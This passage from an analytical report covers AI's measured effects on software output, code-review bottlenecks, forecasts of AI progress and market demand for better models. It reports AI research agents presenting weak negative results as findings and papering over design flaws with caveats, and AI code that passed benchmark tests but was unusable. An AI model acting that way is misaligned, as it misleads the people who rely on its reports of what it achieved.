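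Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.14 and 1.18, neither clearly different from no effect. He and colleagues consider these estimates too low because the methods treat the company-wide surge of early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI. AI very probably raised output, but the size of the increase is still uncertain.

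The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company also spent much more per pull request on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on it rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

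Pull requests are still far from a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and measured their output at six stages. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table adds up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

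| Stage | Output relative to working without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3x |

Some of the 17-fold rise in lines may just be wordier code, but that can't explain why commits rose 180% and releases only 30%.

The effect on customers was even smaller. Developers released about 100,000 new iPhone apps in April 2026, compared with between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have little attention for new ones, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their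 data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for some of the benefit.

### When other steps hold up the work

Common explanations for why AI's gains shrink between tests and outcomes are that tests may overstate what the models can do, organisations may be slow to adapt, or other steps in the work may become the bottleneck.

The bottleneck explanation rests on the same arithmetic that reconciled the 12x polls at Anthropic with a twofold speed-up. If AI makes half of a 100-hour project ten times as fast, the project takes 55 hours and is finished about 1.8 times as fast. In general,

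overall speed-up = 1/(1 − p + p/k)

where *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *k* is how many times faster that share becomes.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 1.7x | 3.6x | 5x |
| 95% | 1.9x | 6.9x | 20x |

If AI already does half of the work ten times as fast, making that half instant would speed up the whole project by only another 10%. Extending the tenfold speed-up from 50% of the work to 80% would nearly double the overall speed. Models could therefore improve quickly at coding for years with little effect on how quickly software gets finished, and then have a large effect once they could also do the remaining steps.

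Demirer and colleagues fitted a similar model to their data, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. With human effort fixed, a standard form of their model gives

growth at the next stage = (0.75/x³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where *x* is growth at the stage before. Even an unlimited supply of code would multiply the next stage's output by only 1.59.

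Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3. Applying the formula five times predicts 1.09 times as many releases, and the measured figure was 1.10. The fit is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the model's two parameters to match these data. Agents that work alongside a developer exceeded the formula's prediction, with a 2.9-fold increase in files changed. Demirer and colleagues infer that these agents also help with later stages, so the bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product.

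Code review was the bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, but the company coped mostly by shifting review to automated tools. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

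The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure wouldn't reveal slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands. In public AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found that pull requests with traces of AI use received less human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

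### Do tests overstate ability?

A bottleneck can't explain failures on work that AI does from start to finish. METR (2026) examined code written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed. At that rate, a score of 60% would mean roughly 30% of the solutions were usable. (OpenAI's audit found the opposite fault in the benchmark, that some tests reject correct code.) METR doesn't consider the rejection rate a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because they couldn't revise their work after criticism as a human programmer would.

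A constant overstatement in benchmark results would not change the trend, just as consistently slow human testers would not change the trend in METR's time-horizon studies. Showing that benchmarks exaggerate the pace of progress would require evidence that the share of unusable work was growing.

Open-ended research provides stronger evidence that AI agents lack some abilities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors graded their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and firmly rejected both.

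The agents started with ideas close to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with time left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the questions with OpenAI's own software, failed in much the same ways.

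Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, a lack of time, money or engineering skill can't explain these failures, which fit METR's finding that models do much worse on work that requires judgement.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

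Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, the AI group's success was about 1.4 times the other group's (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also tended to get further through each task.

Results on computer-based tests were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The people and tasks were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a gap like this could come from either a lack of ability in the models or a bottleneck elsewhere. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which better models might fix. The participants also needed manual skills that they couldn't get from text, and both groups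 rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Learning to use the tools

Slow adaptation is the hardest explanation to test, because the models improve while people are learning to use them. At the company with the twofold target, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with further use. In one of He and colleagues' estimates, output was 1.51 times the original level after three months and 1.99 times after nine. The continued rise could reflect learning or better models, since Anthropic released three major models during the same period. The researchers tried to separate the two effects by adding a fake model release in August 2025, but it appeared to raise output as much as the real ones.

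Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their output fell and then levelled off while they were using Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete had essentially the same model throughout the months studied, and their gains didn't grow after the initial spike. Both results suggest that better models mattered more than practice, although autocomplete is so simple that there may have been little to learn.

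An organisation may adapt more slowly than its individual programmers. Demirer, interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, blamed workflows designed before AI. He suggested smaller teams and more people working on the later stages of development. If he is right, a queue for code review is a bottleneck only until the company reorganises. He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12%, not clearly different from zero, in older ones. Slow adaptation could explain the difference, but so could models that struggle with old and complicated code.

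None of these studies compares companies that reorganised around AI with similar ones that didn't. If both groups used the same models, the comparison would show how much of the missing output better management could recover.

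## Predictions of a slowdown and how they have fared

Field studies lag behind the models, so anyone planning ahead has to rely on forecasts. Since 2022, critics have said several times that AI was hitting a wall. Most of them meant a particular method, usually ever larger pretraining runs, so they could be right about that method and still wrong about what later models would do.

### Gary Marcus in March 2022

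Marcus made the best-known early case for a slowdown in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), when GPT-3 was the most famous language model. He and the computer scientist Ernie Davis had given GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

Marcus argued that bigger models wouldn't necessarily fix such errors, because scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. He added that the laws were only observations and might stop holding. He cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and suggested that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns. He proposed combining neural networks with the explicit manipulation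 of symbols that ordinary software uses. A purely symbolic system had just beaten the best neural networks by 3 to 1 at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time.

Over the next four years, models got much better at reasoning, and their time horizons rose from minutes to hours. But much of that improvement probably came from reinforcement learning and longer inference, which weren't the kind of scaling Marcus was criticising.

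He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual work. Nothing since 2022 has refuted that claim, but it isn't a prediction of a slowdown, because models could improve quickly for many years and still fall short of AGI.

### The disappointing training runs of 2024

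In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were seeing smaller improvements than they had hoped for in their next models. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* summarises the explanations as a shortage of human-written text, rising costs with disappointing results, and energy shortages that had set back training. OpenAI had moved its next model, Orion, into post-training but wasn't ready to release it. Sophie Lebrecht of the Allen Institute for AI told Tech Brew that performance looked saturated in pretraining but post-training still had plenty of room for improvement.

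Lebrecht's view has held up well. The reports of a wall appeared in the second half of 2024, in the middle of the steepest rise in Epoch's index.

Leaks like these can show that people inside a company were disappointed, but they rarely reveal what those people had expected or how much compute the company had used. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which of the explanations on Gwern's list applied. Two years later, OpenAI published some of the missing data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91.

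For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, or less than 0.1 in total since 2022. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for most or all of that drop. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi likewise finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

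The press was largely right that pretraining was no longer producing much improvement, at least in the models OpenAI went on to release. But the models kept improving, contrary to what some readers had concluded from the coverage.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The main exception on OpenAI's chart is GPT-4.5, which the company had called Orion. OpenAI released it in February 2025 without the heavy RL of its reasoning models, so it was close to a pure test of a bigger pretraining run. Its lukewarm reception seemed to confirm the November reports.

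Yet GPT-4.5 has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. The bigger training run made GPT-4.5 much better at predicting text, and OpenAI's later models took about a year to match it. This looks like a case Gwern had described, in which loss falls but users don't find the model much more useful.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the chart as support for his view that pretraining never stalled. GPT-4.5 supports this view, but the long flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 doesn't. Both would be explained if larger pretraining runs still brought gains but OpenAI mostly chose to spend its money elsewhere. The chart plots loss against dates, so nobody outside the company can check whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as a scaling law would predict. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute.

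The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would be harder to predict, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

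GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a much poorer test of scaling. Epoch AI thinks it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so its name was not a good reason to expect a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had better reasons for high expectations. He had thought that a large increase in RL might produce a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that there had been no very large jumps in progress. But he also calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. GPT-5 therefore disappointed him even though progress that year was about 50% faster than its historical rate. Epoch's index has shown no slowdown since then.

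Even the narrower claim that pretraining was finished in 2024 now looks dated. Cotra and Denain find that since February 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast as before. That is a drop of about 0.12 in nine months, more than in the previous three years combined. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The evidence covers only one company and a few recent models.

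### Forecasts that were too fast

Some optimistic predictions have also been wrong. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote in his 2022 essay that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about two years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, says that Kokotajlo's median date for this had already moved to 2028 by publication. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile outcome for speed, so somewhat slower progress wouldn't prove the team wrong.

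The scenario's authors graded its early predictions and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Company revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level, but AI's boost to research productivity, which the rest of the scenario depends on, had reached only 17%.

By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite of their earlier conclusion. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) calculates that, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. AI assistance may have improved that much, but the two assessments also rely on different evidence about the speed-up, which nobody measures well, so neither shows conclusively how accurate *AI 2027* was.

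In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In late 2025, Greenblatt made this prediction testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He would count it as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't automate AI research, or comparable remote work elsewhere, by the start of July 2027. He gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true.

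To avoid waiting until 2027, Greenblatt worked out what someone who believed the prediction should expect before then. He compressed the timeline in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length and moved its end to March 2027.

| Date | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One day of human work | 1.8x |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3x |
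| September 2026 | Many months | About 5x |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | – |

AI missed the September milestone for task length by a wide margin. Greenblatt halves METR's time horizons to estimate performance on a company's own engineering work, which reduces the autumn 2026 horizon from a working week to about 20 hours. The milestone's "many months" would be at least 20 times as long. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

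Greenblatt's own extrapolation was too slow, but it is much closer to the evidence so far than the timeline he built for Anthropic. He expected METR's trend to reach 16 hours by the end of 2026, but the best models had passed about 40 hours by November. He also expected that, by early 2027, AI would roughly double the speed of research engineering and usually complete tasks that take a full working day.

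Anthropic's CEO also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, which Greenblatt thinks didn't happen. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. The "powerful AI" prediction isn't due yet, and Anthropic never gave it a probability. If the probability was about 50%, as Greenblatt assumes, a single miss would be only weak evidence about the company's general forecasting skill.

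### Surveys and prediction platforms

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Seventy-six percent of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect rapid progress, because the question was only whether one approach would achieve a very distant goal. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach, since reasoning models were only a few months old. Despite these limits, people sometimes cite the result as evidence that researchers expect progress to stall.

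The wording of a question can change a survey's forecast by decades. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. But when respondents to the 2023 survey were asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that respondents didn't have a settled view.

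The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

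Short-range forecasts are easier to grade, and experts have mostly been too cautious. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its current panel is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to distrust the panel's benchmark forecasts, but a weaker reason to distrust its dates for AGI, because benchmark scores have improved much more than AI's usefulness at work.

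On the prediction platform Metaculus, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" has moved later even as models have improved. In July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters put it at August 2028. One reason may be that the question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including exploring every room in the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. A forecaster might think a model could already pass most of these tests and still choose a late date, because developers have little reason to try. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes such platforms for offering few questions and for resolution criteria that often trip people up.

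### Who changed their minds in November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before caused the largest recent revisions to forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much". Three months later, in the new update, every author expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

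Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland's median for a more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, had recently moved later, from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026. The authors now give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

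Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They then kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimates, and the median date from those runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

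These methods agree partly because most of them take the recent speed-up as given. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use for May. They also haven't worked out why their model failed, which is a reason to be wary of its new dates.

thezvi changed his view only slightly, because he thought the companies' earlier statements already implied an acceleration. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and worries that others are overreacting. At the other extreme, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. He sees a "reasonable chance" of a world where, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government.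 Mother Jones describes forecasts that short as outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover.

Naam did not revise his prediction, because he thinks that internal data from OpenAI and Google contradict both *AI 2027* and METR's trend. OpenAI's data from 18 November partly support him. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on an index similar to the one METR used for Anthropic. Six days later, Cotra and Denain published their analysis of the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Both results could be right, since a fall in loss does not always raise test scores proportionally, as GPT-4.5 had already shown.

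The revisions are weaker evidence than one might expect from their number, because the forecasters belong to what Mother Jones calls a small world and many of them were reacting to the same heavily redacted report. The new forecasts may also be hard to grade, because Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. If companies or governments do slow it, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher and nobody would know whether the forecast had been wrong.

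## The argument that AI systems are already good enough

Most forecasts of a slowdown assume that developers will run into technical limits. Progress could also slow because buyers are satisfied, even if developers know how to build better models. That argument has three premises:

1. Most uses of AI have a quality ceiling, above which a better answer is worth little or nothing extra.
2. Current models are close to the ceiling for most uses.
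3. Each further gain in capability costs exponentially more.

The conclusion is that buyers will stop paying for better models and developers will turn to cheaper, smaller ones.

A model can be good enough for one use, such as suggesting recipes. It can also be good enough for most users, if they only want help of that kind. Neither implies that investment in better models will stop, because a minority of users may supply most of the money.

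### Supersonic aircraft and disk drives

The computer scientist Colin Raffel makes the case tentatively in *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), using a comparison from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. When Boeing developed the 747 in the mid-1960s, aircraft had been getting faster for years, and the company's main project was a supersonic airliner. About sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747. Halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the noise and great expense of supersonic aircraft.

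Raffel finds it hard to imagine groundbreaking benefits from better models in areas where current ones already help a lot. A model that suggests a taco recipe doesn't need to be able to solve open problems in mathematics. He also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Claude Fable to fix a simple bug in an app's interface. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots before changing two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better, and that developers should perhaps shrink good-enough models instead of scaling up.

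The comparison with aircraft has weaknesses. A supersonic airliner is expensive on every flight, but the cost of reaching a given AI capability falls severalfold a year. A faster plane can save at most the few hours the crossing takes, whereas a more reliable model can do jobs that earlier models couldn't do at all, much as a plane with a longer range can reach new destinations.

Raffel's premise about cost is mostly right, but the fivefold yearly rise he gives for training costs is closer to the growth in compute. Costs have risen more slowly. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in compute suggests that the price of further progress isn't fixed. Raffel counts energy use and other harms to outsiders among the costs, but buyers who don't pay for those harms have little reason to stop buying because of them.

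The business scholar Clayton Christensen described a similar pattern in the 1990s. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) restates his argument that technology in many industries improves faster than customers' needs grow. Established companies then "overshoot" by selling more performance than many customers can use, which lets newcomers sell products that are worse on the usual measures but cheaper or more convenient. Christensen's main example was disk drives, where established companies kept adding capacity for their existing customers while newcomers sold smaller drives for new kinds of computer. The drives went from 5.25 inches for desktop computers to 3.5 inches for laptops (Harvard Magazine, *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation*, 2014).

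Overshoot seems to be rarer than the theory implies. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, surveyed experts on 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had used as examples. In 60, the experts thought the established companies weren't exceeding customers' needs and weren't likely to. Only seven cases fitted all four parts of the theory.

One reason was that needs often grew along with performance. When local computer networks got faster, customers found uses for the extra bandwidth. Apple used the first Macintosh's powerful chip to run a graphical interface that made computers easier for beginners. Some of the experts may have misjudged their cases. But Christensen chose these cases as good illustrations, so overshoot is probably no more common elsewhere.

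The theory doesn't predict that progress will stop, either. The newcomers' products also improve and gradually win over more demanding customers. Overshoot in AI might therefore change which companies lead the market without slowing model progress.

### A recipe and a 50-step task

Whether a better model is worth its price depends on how much an error costs and how many chances there are to make one. In an invented example, a buyer has two jobs and can use either a cheap model or one that costs 25 times as much. The first job is to write a recipe, which takes one step, and a bad recipe wastes $2 of ingredients. The second takes 50 steps and is worth $100 when finished, but a single error makes the result worthless. Errors are independent, as in the per-step formula for long tasks.

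| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per step | $0.002 | $0.05 |
| Chance that a step is right | 98% | 99.5% |
| Recipe: price plus average waste | 4.2 cents | 6 cents |
| 50 steps: price | $0.10 | $2.50 |
| 50 steps: chance of success | 36% | 78% |
| 50 steps: average value after paying for the model | $36 | $75 |

The cheap model is the better buy for recipes. Its price and the occasional ruined dinner together cost the buyer 4.2 cents per recipe, so even a perfect model would be worth no more than that. For the long job, the expensive model costs $2.40 more but leaves the buyer $39 better off on average.

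If a program can check the finished job for free, the cheap model becomes the better buy. The buyer can rerun it until it succeeds, at an average cost of 27 cents, compared with $3.21 for the expensive model. This supports Raffel's advice to build better systems around modest models. But if each check costs more than about $2, the price of two and a half minutes of work at $50 an hour, the expensive model is the better buy again.

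Better models can also create demand that nobody could have seen in earlier sales. Suppose a new model gets 99.9% of steps right. It saves less than a cent per recipe compared with the expensive model, but it succeeds at a 500-step job 61% of the time instead of 8%. Few people would have paid for an 8% chance of success, so a survey of existing customers would have found little interest in such jobs.

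Current models clearly have room to improve on long jobs, as OpenAI's figures for research tasks and Epoch's tests on its own office work showed.

### Why casual users may see no progress

The premise that models are near the ceiling looks much stronger for casual use. The Information's *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* (2025) reported that big model upgrades used to make usage surge. But in 2025, according to several OpenAI employees, a smarter model didn't seem to matter to most people using ChatGPT. These are only impressions, but they are more credible than most sellers' claims because they reflect badly on the product.

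The two models in the table show how this could happen while AI was improving quickly. Someone who asks three simple questions a week would get a bad answer from the cheap model about every four months and from the expensive one about every 15 months, a difference few people would notice. But if a programmer gave both models 50-step jobs, the expensive one would succeed more than twice as often.

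Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argues that AI progress in 2025 was easy to miss. Models were already more than good enough for the average question, and the clearest advances were in coding agents, which most people never use. The longest time horizon METR had measured rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes in about a year. Each release was also a fairly small step, so even people who followed the news could overlook the total improvement.

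Some people who ignore better models are not satisfied with the current ones either. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), points to people who open ChatGPT only once or twice a week and can't think of a use for it on most days. OpenAI calls this a "capability gap" between what models can do and what people do with them. In The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo says models can do far more than most people experience. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view, and Evans suspects the real problem is that the company hasn't found a product these people need. If so, a better product might still give them a reason to pay.

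According to Evans, at least 90% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so OpenAI has an obvious financial reason to serve them with cheaper models. The practice is therefore weak evidence that free users are satisfied. Evans thinks OpenAI wants advertising revenue partly so that it can afford to give free users its most powerful models, in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more. That plan would make little sense if OpenAI were sure that better models made no difference to them.

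Slower user growth doesn't show much either. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out that by mid-2025, three in ten internet users in rich countries used ChatGPT weekly, which leaves less room to grow. In India, the number of daily users rose sevenfold in a year.

### What business buyers choose

The most detailed evidence on demand comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which app developers send requests to hundreds of models, and confirms many of its findings with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Demirer also co-wrote the study of GitHub developers, and three of the four researchers have ties to Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young technology companies, so they aren't typical of all businesses.

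Demirer and colleagues rated models on Artificial Analysis' index, where the best model of December 2025 scored just over 0.7. The median token came from a model that scored 0.44, and even the 90th percentile was only about 0.6. The average score of the models used ranged from 0.32 for translation to 0.51 for programming. They conclude that, for many uses, the extra capability of frontier models doesn't seem to justify their price. This is good evidence that many uses have a quality ceiling, or at least a point where more quality isn't worth the money.

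But the quality that buyers chose was rising. The median had been 0.30 in January 2025. If that had been enough, buyers could have kept it and paid far less, because the price of any given capability was falling steeply. Instead, the average price per token stayed roughly constant and buyers got better models. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis describe this as upgrading in a passage of the study's journal version that asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

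Some of the rise in the median may have come from a change in who was buying. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent usage, and any growth in its share over the year would have raised the median even if every translator had kept the same model. In trivia and marketing, the most popular model in December was still not the latest version.

Programmers moved to new models almost immediately. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60% of all usage, and none of them had existed in February. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis, found that a new model's usage typically settles within weeks. However, new versions of closed models often cost about the same as the old ones, so switching shows only that buyers want a better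 model at the same price, not that they would pay more for it.

Other buyers keep using an old model after a better one appears, although OpenRouter makes it easy to switch. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* suggests that trying out a new model may be costly, or that customers have built their applications around the old one, so continued use doesn't necessarily mean they are satisfied with it.

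Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same index score. Open models' share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. If the 90% discount applied to all of their December usage, they would have received only about 3% of the money spent that month. If buyers cared only about reaching a sufficient score, open models should have taken most of the market.

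The drop since August came largely from the success of xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap closed model, rather than from a return to the frontier. Buyers may have avoided open models because of privacy worries, weaker customer support or faults that the index doesn't capture.

One would expect a split market if buyers' needs differ. In the model behind Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, customers who gain little from AI move to cheap open models, while those who gain a lot keep paying for premium ones. Real customers can also move in either direction, and some American businesses switched to cheaper models in 2026.

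Open models are catching up quickly. Writing in July 2026, Raffel cites many reports that recent ones, running on modest home computers, are nearly as useful for programming as the best closed models of late 2025. That would be a lag of roughly seven to nine months. A lag that short limits how long a company can charge extra for any one ability. But small models often improve by imitating larger ones, so they might improve more slowly if developers stopped building those.

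### What revenue says about demand

The companies selling the most capable models are growing quickly, which would be surprising if most of the money came from buyers who think existing systems are good enough. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second. Its source is an unnamed person familiar with what OpenAI told investors. Anthropic reported about $17 billion, up around 47%.

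At that rate, their combined revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year. This is close to the 4.7-fold growth that Todd calculated for frontier companies in 2025, but well below his eightfold annual rate for early 2026. Todd had asked whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it had less market share left to take from OpenAI, and in the third quarter its growth fell short of that rate.

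The companies' revenue totals are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (ixbt.com, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). Annualised revenue, which scales a short period's sales up to a full year, is even less reliable. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that OpenAI's annualised figure went from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of a different accounting treatment.

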